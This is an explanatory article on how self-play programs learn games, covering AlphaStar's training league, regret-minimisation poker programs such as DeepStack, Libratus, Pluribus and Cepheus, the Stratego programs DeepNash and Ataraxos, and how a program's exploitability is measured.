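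How many past versions a program needs depends on the width of the spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the pool contains a complete cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the pool must come from a higher cluster. They also simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of the pool with the weakest strategy that beat the pool on average. With small pools, training cycled. Pools above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost all the real games, but no pool size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

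### AlphaStar's league

The most elaborate remedy is the league that DeepMind built for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, while seeing only part of the map. They choose among three races with different units, and some armies counter others much as paper beats rock. *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong players.

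*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents in three roles. The league periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new opponent, and had almost 900 players by the end.

- Three main agents, one per race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
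- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. Each entered the league after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, then went back to its starting weights to look for another weakness.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. They sometimes went back to their starting weights too.

When choosing among past players, a main agent normally met each opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is its chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive constant. If p = 2 and the agent beats three opponents with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, it plays about 1% of these games against the easiest, 28% against the middle one and 71% against the hardest. The agent therefore plays often against a rare but effective counter-strategy that would barely affect its average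 result over hundreds of opponents.

An exploiter does not need to be good at StarCraft in general. DeepMind compares it to a practice partner who helps a friend improve by exposing their flaws. Zhang and colleagues note that this help takes a lot of compute. Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, and nine of them were exploiters rather than the players DeepMind wanted.

### Which parts of the league mattered

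Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in shorter training runs, on one map and with one race. The table compares ways of choosing opponents in runs without exploiters. The last column gives the win rate against whichever past version was hardest to beat, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Against hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
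| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play against the latest version produced a far higher Elo rating than fictitious self-play. But the resulting program typically lost to its hardest past version more than half the time, so it was getting stronger overall while forgetting how to deal with some of its earlier strategies. Elo ratings barely reflected this weakness. The mixed method's 21-point lead over plain self-play predicts a win rate of only 53%, although the two methods' win rates against their hardest past versions differed by 25 percentage points.

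Adding main exploiters further raised the main agents' Elo, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of how hard the whole league was to exploit rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

Human games mattered even more. Without them, reinforcement learning reached an Elo of only 149, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Imitating human players alone gave 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitator reached 1,020. Adding a penalty for straying too far from human choices raised this to 1,400, and adding rewards for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. The full system's imitation stage used 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.

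Vinyals and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it switches to aircraft, it plays worse at first, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to use aircraft well. Past versions and exploiters can keep a program from forgetting strategies, but someone has to discover those strategies first, and in StarCraft people had already discovered many of them.

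The full league did not seem to cycle through the same strategies. When Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium mixture of all the league's players at successive points in training, most of the weight was on recent players. The main exploiters also became less successful over time. Both results involve only the league's own players, so they can't rule out a counter-strategy that none of those players had found.

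*TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller project, had trouble getting the same benefit. It reports that giving each exploiter as many training steps as AlphaStar's exploiters had would have taken more than ten days per round. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent and fell further behind as training continued.

The final AlphaStar agents played 90 games on StarCraft's public ladder and won 61. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. They played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the ladder, so few people could have studied them and prepared for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues state that these games did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if opponents could play it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, praised its original strategies but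 said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

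## How does self-play cope with hidden information in poker and Stratego?

AlphaStar dealt with StarCraft II's hidden map by training against a league of agents. The leading poker programs relied more on theory and used self-play to approach a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value on average, even if the opponent knows the strategy. AlphaZero's method does not carry over directly to poker, because hidden cards change both the best way to play and the value of a position.

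### Why a poker position has no value of its own

A very small poker game shows the difficulty. Ann and Ben each put one chip into the pot. Ann gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Ben always gets a king. Ann can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet another chip. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding a second chip, and then the higher card wins. Ann should always bet with the ace, so the only question for her is how often to bluff by betting with the queen. Her average winnings per hand, in chips, are:

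| Ann bluffs | Ben always folds to a bet | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1/2 |
| One time in three | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always | 1 | 0 |

Bluffing one time in three guarantees Ann a third of a chip, while always bluffing or never bluffing guarantees her nothing. Ben can hold her to a third of a chip by calling two bets in three. Both players therefore have to randomise. Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that a game of perfect information, by contrast, always has an optimal policy without any randomness.

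Now suppose Ben has to respond to a bet. If he calls, he loses two chips on average if Ann never bluffs, one chip if she bluffs one time in three, and nothing if she always bluffs. Ben sees the same cards and chips in all three cases. The value of his position depends on how Ann would have played a queen, even in a hand where she has the ace. A value function that gives each position a single number, as AlphaZero's does, therefore has no correct number to learn.

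Simple self-play also cycles through the same strategies in these games. If Ann never bluffs, Ben learns to fold to every bet. Ann then learns to bluff every time, Ben learns to call every time, and Ann goes back to never bluffing.

### Regret matching

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching, a way out of such cycles, in 2000. The method keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose you play rock against paper and lose 1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won 1, so your regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. You choose your next move at random, in proportion to the positive regrets, so the probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

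If you then play scissors and the opponent plays rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next mix is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

None of these mixes is safe to use by itself. An opponent who knew the method could work out the next mix and play the best response to it, and the mixes keep oscillating during training. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the mixes approaches equilibrium.

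To prove this, let u be the first player's average payoff over many rounds of self-play, and let R₁ and R₂ be the two players' average regrets for not always playing their best single move. The first player's best single move would have averaged u + R₁ over those rounds, which is also its payoff against the second player's average policy. Likewise, a best response to the first player's average policy would hold the first player to u − R₂. The value of the game lies between these two payoffs, so the gap between them, R₁ + R₂, is the sum of the two average policies' exploitabilities. If both average regrets are 0.01, neither average policy can have an exploitability above 0.02.

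Under regret matching, the bound on average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so playing a hundred times as many rounds makes it ten times smaller. The argument relies on the zero-sum property to treat the payoff u as both the first player's gain and the second player's loss, so it fails when there is a third player.

### Extending regret to a whole game

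Poker involves a long series of decisions, and a complete policy covers all of them. Listing every complete policy and tracking regret for each would be hopeless. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a program can instead track regret separately at each decision point. Keeping these separate regrets small keeps the regret for the whole game small, so self-play can find an equilibrium. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), gives each action a at a decision point I the value

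v(I, a) = Σ_h π_−i(h) u_i(h, a).

Each h is a full situation, including the hidden cards, that fits what player i can see. The weight π_−i(h) is the probability that the deal and the other player's choices lead to h. The payoff u_i(h, a) is what player i earns on average by choosing a at h. The method is called "counterfactual" because the weight leaves out player i's own earlier choices, so the action is valued as if player i had tried to reach h. A program can therefore keep learning about situations that its current policy avoids.

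In the small game, suppose both players start by choosing evenly at random. When Ann has the queen, betting averages −0.5 chips and checking −1, so her random mix averages −0.75. Her regret is 0.25 for betting and −0.25 for checking, so in the second round she always bluffs. Ben faces as many bluffs as aces in the first round, so calling does better than folding, and in the second round he always calls. Ann's bluff now loses two chips where a check would lose one, which raises her regret for checking by 1, to 0.75. Her regret for betting stays at 0.25, so she bluffs a quarter of the time in the third round. Her bluffing rate has gone from 50% to 100% to 25%, but its average over many rounds approaches one in three.

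Programs for full-sized poker usually sample the game tree. In the version Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, the program simulates a hand, then goes back over one player's decisions and calculates what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because it has access to every player's cards and policy in its own simulations. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar learned from games without this systematic review of the actions they did not take.

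### DeepStack

The main test for these methods was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. The game has more than 10^160 decision points. The version with fixed bet sizes has about 10^14, few enough that the program Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015.

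Earlier programs shrank the no-limit game by treating similar hands and similar bets as identical, and solved the smaller game in advance. One of them, Claudico, lost to professionals in 2015 by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Professionals regard a margin of 50 thousandths as sizeable, and folding every hand costs 750.)

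*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) replaced solving the game in advance with a new calculation at every turn. It tracks the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far. It also keeps, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win from that point. At each turn, DeepStack uses CFR to find a policy that respects these limits, plays one action from it and discards the policy.

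Early in a hand, solving to the end would take too long, so a neural network estimates the values beyond a certain depth. Its inputs are the shared cards, the pot and the probability that each player holds each possible hand, and it returns a value for each hand. This solves Ben's problem, because the network evaluates a position together with the ways both players might have reached it.

Moravčík and colleagues trained their networks on solved poker situations rather than on who won complete games. They generated 10 million random situations with four shared cards and used CFR to solve them to the end of the hand, allowing only a few bet sizes. They trained one network on these solutions, used it to help solve a million situations with three shared cards, and trained a second network on those. The rules supply the payoffs at the end of the hand, as in AlphaZero, but an error in the first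 network could pass into the second.

Moravčík and colleagues also proved a limit on how exploitable the method can be:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T.

Here ε is the largest error in the network's values, T is the number of CFR rounds at each turn, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only two or three bet sizes besides going all-in, so the guarantee no longer holds. With this restriction, each calculation takes less than five seconds on one graphics card.

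### Taking the luck out of the score

In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand. Luck with the cards makes such averages noisy, and even the 80,000 hands of the Claudico match may have been too few to separate players of clearly different skill.

Moravčík and colleagues reduced the noise with a technique called AIVAT. Before each card is dealt, AIVAT estimates the position's average value to the program over all the cards that might come. If the actual card raises that estimate by 300, AIVAT subtracts 300 from the program's score. These corrections average zero over all possible cards, so they don't favour either side, even if the estimates are poor. AIVAT corrects in the same way for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities are known, but it can't do so for the human's choices.

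The corrected margin was 486. The correction reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so each corrected hand is about as informative as 44 uncorrected ones. The margin is more than 20 standard deviations from zero, so luck cannot explain it.

The size of the margin is less meaningful. Only 11 players finished the requested 3,000 hands. They lost 394 per hand, which implies that the other 22 lost about 740, roughly what folding every hand would have lost. DeepStack beat ten of the 11 finishers by a statistically significant margin. The participants were not specialists in the two-player game, and few had much reason to play their best because only the top three won prizes.

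### Libratus

Libratus played stronger opponents. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe three parts to the program:

- A "blueprint", which sampled CFR produced in advance by self-play on a simplified game. Libratus followed it in the first two betting rounds.
- A more detailed calculation for the rest of the hand, which Libratus usually began in the third round and repeated when the opponent chose an unexpected bet size.
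- A self-improver, which ran overnight, picked about three bet sizes that the humans had used often and the blueprint lacked, and worked out responses to them.

The second part needs care because the best play in one part of a hidden-information game depends on play elsewhere. A program that assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint can find a policy that works well against the blueprint but badly against anyone who has departed from it. In one small test game, this assumption made the policy almost ten times as exploitable. Libratus instead lets an imaginary opponent choose, for every hand, between entering the new calculation and taking the amount that the blueprint estimates the hand is worth. The new policy has to make entering unattractive with as many hands as possible. If the estimates are accurate, the opponent gains little from the new policy, whatever cards they hold.

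In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who split $200,000 based on their results. It beat all four, winning an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which is only a rough guide but leaves little doubt that Libratus was stronger. They note that it treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match.

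Tests against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, show that the strength came from recalculating during play. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the version that recalculated won by 63 ± 28. Computing the blueprint also took millions of processor-core hours and terabytes of memory, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018).

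### Six players and no guarantee

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, played the more common six-player game. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server and cost about $144 in cloud computing. It cost less partly because Pluribus relied more on search during play and stopped that search before the end of the hand.

Stopping a search early is risky when information is hidden. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors searches one move ahead and assumes the opponent will then choose evenly at random. Rock, paper and scissors all score 0, so the program has no reason to avoid playing rock every time, and an opponent who notices will play paper. Pluribus prevents this by letting every player in the search choose among four policies for the rest of the hand. These are the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced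 policy then scores poorly because an opponent can choose one of the four that exploits it.

With six players, the proof that average policies converge no longer applies. Even a perfect equilibrium policy would not guarantee against losing, because it offers no protection when several other players change their policies at once.

A game can also have several equilibria, and players who each follow a different one may not end up in equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose places on a ring and try to be far from everyone else. If the ring is a clock face and there are three players, then 12, 4 and 8, in player order, is an equilibrium, and so is 4, 8 and 12. If the first player follows the first equilibrium and the third player follows the second, both end up at 12. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can follow different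 equilibria and their policies still form an equilibrium.

Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans in practice. In one experiment, Pluribus sat with five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. In the other, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. After AIVAT, the results were:

| Format | Hands | Pluribus's margin | Standard error |
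|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five humans | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one human | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

The statistical evidence for Pluribus is much weaker than for DeepStack or Libratus. The first result has a p-value of 0.028 on a one-sided test, but a two-sided 95% interval just includes zero. Two positive results make luck an unlikely explanation, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain. Fixed aliases let the humans in the first experiment track each opponent's habits, and Pluribus's steady winnings suggest that they found no serious weakness in 12 days.

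### DeepNash and the size of Stratego

The poker programs track every hand a player might hold. This is practical in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands, but not in the board game Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways. Each player tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights.

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, presented DeepMind's program DeepNash, which avoided the problem by not searching. It learned through self-play with Regularised Nash Dynamics, a method that damps the cycling by penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy. Once learning settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference and the process repeats.

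DeepNash learned to bluff in Stratego. In one game it chased an opponent's colonel, one of the strongest pieces, with a weak scout. The opponent mistook the scout for the even stronger marshal and sent a spy to ambush it, and DeepNash captured the spy.

DeepNash won 84% of its games against experts on the website Gravon and reached an all-time top-three ranking there. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that these results overstated its strength. Most players had left Gravon by then, and the remaining opponents were far below the top level. They also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but later games support their argument. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration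 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

### How Ataraxos learned

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also starts from random play and learns from wins and losses, but it adds search. Each update balances three aims. In simplified form, it looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − β KL(π, π_old).

The first term is the average estimated value q of the moves that π chooses. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term, the regularisation, pulls the policy towards random play, ρ, with strength α. The third term keeps the policy near the current one, π_old, and a smaller β allows a larger update.

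Ataraxos begins with large updates and strong regularisation, which pulls its policy towards randomness, and reduces both during training. A strong pull would keep Ann and Ben from swinging between always and never bluffing, so the program can learn quickly from large updates. But the same pull would keep Ann bluffing too often, so it has to weaken. As it does, large updates could restart the cycle, so they have to shrink too. Sokota and colleagues compare the policy's randomness to a reserve of energy. When the pull weakened too quickly, the program improved fast at first but used up its randomness, which stopped further learning and often left it easy to exploit.

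After self-play, Ataraxos trains a belief network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, one at a time, from what a player can see. The training games supply the right answers. During a match, the program draws possible arrangements from this network and plays out each candidate move from them, up to 40 moves ahead, using its policy for both sides. It averages the predicted results and uses them for one more update of the same kind, which applies only to the current move. If the policy is evenly split between two moves and the search values one of them 0.02 higher, the update makes the split about 71% to 29%, so the program stays unpredictable even when it searches.

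Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search added:

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with guesses that assume random play | 2,148 |
| Search with no penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1,733 |

With the full search, the program has a predicted win rate of 67% against the version without search. In the last row, the search is free to choose whatever looks best, and it learns to exploit quirks in the program's own policy, because that policy plays both sides in the simulations. Other opponents do not share those quirks, so the program ends up far weaker than it would be without search.

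### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with four world championships. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Its training cost less than $8,000 and used about 160 million games, compared with an estimated $3 million or more and 5.5 billion games for DeepNash.

Niemeijer had an advantage in being able to study Ataraxos between games over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who helped to develop DeepNash, called this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer earned $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

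Ignoring draws, an evenly matched player would win at least 15 of 16 games about once in 3,900 tries. The games were not independent, since Niemeijer was adapting, but that should have lowered the program's score. The match is therefore better evidence than DeepNash's games on Gravon, where nobody was looking for a weakness. Still, 20 games give one person little time to search a game of this size, and a computer trained to beat Ataraxos might find a weakness he missed.

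Niemeijer got more practice against Ataraxos in Barrage Stratego, a smaller variant. He first played 50 games against its network without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the version with search, which arranged its pieces using the same policy. Even with that practice, he won only 14, lost 31 and drew 5. The same general method also set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

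### Fog of War chess, and the noise of random play

Search has also worked in Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. DeepStack and Libratus organise their calculations around what both players know, such as the shared cards and the bets, but Fog of War chess has very little of this common knowledge. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, developed a search that does not depend on it. Their program, Obscuro, was the first to play the game at a superhuman level and was significantly stronger than the best earlier program and human players, including the world's best.

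Random play also makes learning harder. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows this with matching pennies, a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the second player chooses evenly at random, the first player's choice doesn't affect the chance of winning, but every game still ends in a win or a loss, so a program that learns from these results will keep rewarding and punishing choices that were equally good. In many other learning problems this noise fades as the program settles on the best action, but an equilibrium policy has to stay random.

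Fan and Farina reduced the noise by training a network with access to the hidden information to estimate the value of every action, then averaging over the actions the players might have chosen. Like CFR, their method learns from actions that nobody took. It lowered exploitability by more than 15% in games small enough to measure it exactly. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, their program came out ahead of Slumbot, a strong poker program, without searching during play.

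## How is a program's loss to its worst opponent measured?

Pim Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos. A program's worst opponent would have a complete copy of its policy and unlimited time to plan against it. That opponent would play the best response, and the program's exploitability is how much the program would lose to it, relative to the value of the game. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly for small games and for one form of poker that people play competitively. In bigger games they have to build an attacker and measure how much it wins, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

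### The formula

If v_i is the value of the game to player i, and u_i is player i's average payoff, the exploitability of a policy π_i is

ε(π_i) = v_i − min u_i(π_i, π_−i),

where the minimum is over every policy π_−i that the opponent could use. Suppose a program plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.25 and scissors with 0.25. An opponent who always makes the same move gets these results:

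| Opponent's move | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, because mixing in other moves would lower the opponent's average payoff below 0.25. The value of the game is 0, so the program's exploitability is 0.25.

Nobody knows the value of most large games. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) avoids the problem by having the program play both seats equally often. The two seats' values are negatives of each other, so they cancel, and the exploitability is the average of what the two best responses win.

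In the small poker game with Ann and Ben, a program might never bluff as Ann and always call as Ben. When the program plays Ann, its best opponent folds to every bet and breaks even. When it plays Ben, its best opponent never bluffs and wins half a chip per hand. The program's exploitability is the average of these two results, a quarter of a chip per hand, and we can calculate it without knowing the game's value of one-third.

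### Working back through the tree

To find a best response in a game of perfect information, we work back from the ends of the game, much as in minimax. The calculation picks the opponent's best move at each of the opponent's turns, and at each of the program's turns it averages over the program's possible moves, weighted by how likely the program is to play them.

Hidden cards add a complication, because the opponent has to choose the same action in every situation that looks the same. Suppose Ann bluffs with half of her queens. She then bets with an ace in half of all hands and with a queen in a quarter of them. Ben sees only the bet, so the calculation adds up both cases:

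- Calling loses two chips to the ace and wins two from the queen, which is worth −2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = −1/2.
- Folding loses one chip either way, which is worth −1 × 3/4 = −3/4.

Ben should call. In the remaining quarter of hands, Ann checks a queen and Ben wins a chip, so his total is −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4. Ann's policy guarantees her an average of 1/4 of a chip per hand. She could have guaranteed 1/3, so the policy's exploitability is the difference, 1/12. A calculation that let Ben fold to aces and call queens would give him a better result than any real opponent could get, because a real opponent can't see Ann's card.

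This method visits every state of the game once. Two-player limit hold'em, the version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10^17 states, which would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues cut this to about a day with four improvements:

- They walked through the public situations only, meaning the bets and shared cards. For each one they worked out how likely the tested program was to have got there with each possible hand, then reused that list for every hand the best response might hold. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
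- When the players show their cards, only the order of the hands matters. Sorting the hands and keeping running totals of the weaker and stronger ones was 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair.
- Suits are interchangeable until more cards appear. Treating equivalent deals as one made the tree 21.5 times smaller, provided that the tested program also treated them alike.
- The rest of the work split into 24,570 independent parts of about four and a half minutes each. That is 76 days for one processor, or just over a day for 72.

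The calculation gave the first exact scores for programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table shows the scores of some of the 2010 entrants, in milliblinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

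Rockhopper was the top-ranked program and narrowly beat Hyperborean, yet it was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO won a separate event for the highest winnings against all the entrants, although it would have lost 399 milliblinds a hand to a best response, more than half the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand.

Johanson and colleagues also found that more training could make a program more exploitable. The programs trained on a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical. As training went on, their exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

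### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

Cepheus brought the exploitability of limit hold'em play close to zero. Bowling, Burch and colleagues trained it with a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation that never lets an action's total regret fall below zero (*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017). The program therefore tries an action with a bad record again as soon as it starts to look useful. Training made 1,579 passes through the whole game and took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or about 900 core-years.

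The policy from the end of training has an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds per hand. The average policy over all the passes was more exploitable, even though the original theory is about averages. The two best responses also show that the value of the game to the dealer is between 87.7 and 89.7 milliblinds per hand, which proves the common belief that the dealer has a large advantage.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved", by which they mean that a lifetime of perfect play against Cepheus would not be enough to show with 95% confidence that it is imperfect. A player who made the best response to Cepheus without a mistake, for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the standard error of the average is 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or about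 0.64 milliblinds. Reaching 95% confidence would take an average win of at least 1.64 standard errors, or about 1.05 milliblinds, which is more than the player's expected win. Cepheus would have at least a one in 20 chance of finishing ahead.

Having a nearly perfect player made it possible to check what matches against such a player reveal about older programs. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play about two million hands against each of the University of Alberta's earlier programs:

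| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 27.4 ± 2.9 | 298 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 ± 2.7 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 ± 2.6 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 ± 2.5 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 ± 2.4 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 ± 2.6 | 37 |

The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than the 2008 one but was far more exploitable. It had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case. The last two programs lost to Cepheus at about the same rate, although one was nearly three times as exploitable as the other. Cepheus plays the same policy against everyone rather than adapting to exploit each opponent's weaknesses. It wins only what opponents lose through mistakes against that policy, so even a perfect opponent is a poor test of how much a program could lose.

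### Exact scores for training methods

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that computes exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games of moderate size. The smallest, a bluffing game called Liar's Dice, has 236 million states. The other four are versions of noughts and crosses and of Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. All four use nine-cell boards on which the players can't see each other's moves. The largest has 29.3 billion states, and limit hold'em has about 30 million times as many.

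Rudolph and colleagues used these games to test the common belief that hidden information calls for specialised methods. Researchers had built such methods on fictitious play, policy-space response oracles and counterfactual regret minimisation because simple self-play can go round in circles, as Ann and Ben did. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods would do at least as well if properly tuned. These methods can also keep a policy partly random and limit the size of each update, as Ataraxos did. The amount of randomness that works in games with hidden information is larger than is usual for single-player problems, so earlier researchers may never have tried it.

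They compared three generic policy-gradient methods with one method from each of the specialised families and with the method behind DeepNash. For each method and game, they ran 50 combinations of settings three times each, then reran the best five ten times each with new random seeds so that a lucky first run would not count. They did 7,000 runs in all.

None of the other four methods outperformed the generic ones. DeepNash's method and the one based on fictitious play nearly matched or equalled them in a few cases. The method based on regret minimisation was uncompetitive in every game, and policy-space response oracles succeeded only occasionally, mostly in one version of Hex. The generic methods performed about equally well. Direct matches gave a similar ranking, so win rates were not misleading here.

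Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are much alike, and that they tested only one variant from each family of specialised methods, though dozens exist. They stopped every run after 10 million steps, when preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods were still improving. They had also predicted the result before tuning the methods they expected to lose, and they ask readers to scrutinise that tuning. The results are good evidence that researchers had dismissed the generic methods too early, but weaker evidence that the specialised ones are inferior in general.

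### A simple opponent for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em is far too large for an exact calculation of a program's loss to its worst opponent. Until 2016, researchers compared no-limit programs only by playing them against each other, and the best ones seemed very close in strength. In that year's competition, the winning margin in each match among the top three was less than 24 milliblinds per hand.

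Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, an attacker that needs little compute. It can query how the tested program would act with any hand, but it doesn't see the program's actual cards. At each turn it takes three steps.

First, it updates the probability that the program holds each possible hand. If the program would bet with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones, and the two were equally likely before, a bet makes a strong hand three times as likely as a weak one. Next, it works out its chance of winning, w, if neither side bets again, by dealing out every possible set of remaining shared cards. Finally, it compares its options. Folding counts as 0, and calling is worth

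w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling.

For a bet, the attacker also works out the probability f that the program folds, and its chance of winning, w′, against the hands that would not fold. When there is no earlier bet to match, betting an amount a is worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × a].

Suppose the pot is 10 chips and the attacker has a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth 3 chips. If the attacker bets 10, the program folds 60% of the time, and the attacker has a 20% chance of winning against the remaining hands. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 chips, so the attacker bluffs.

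The attacker looks one action ahead and ignores all later betting, so it is far from a perfect opponent. Its average winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability, because no legal strategy can win more on average than the best response.

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1, which had finished second and third in 2016, and two older versions of Hyperborean. They could not get the winner, Baby Tartanian8, in time. The table shows the attacker's winnings in milliblinds per hand:

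| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes in every round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Even after allowing for luck, each program could lose more than 3,180 milliblinds per hand. Any of them would have lost less than a quarter as much against this attacker by folding every hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

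Local best response did much better when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two rounds. Without this restriction, it bet too much too early, and the program folded before there was much in the pot and before local best response could get more information about the program's cards. The same fault appears against a player who always calls, for whom the best response is known. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response waits until all the cards are dealt, then bets everything whenever it is more likely than not to win, and makes about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response made 34 when it could bet in every round, and 49 when it could bet only in the last two.

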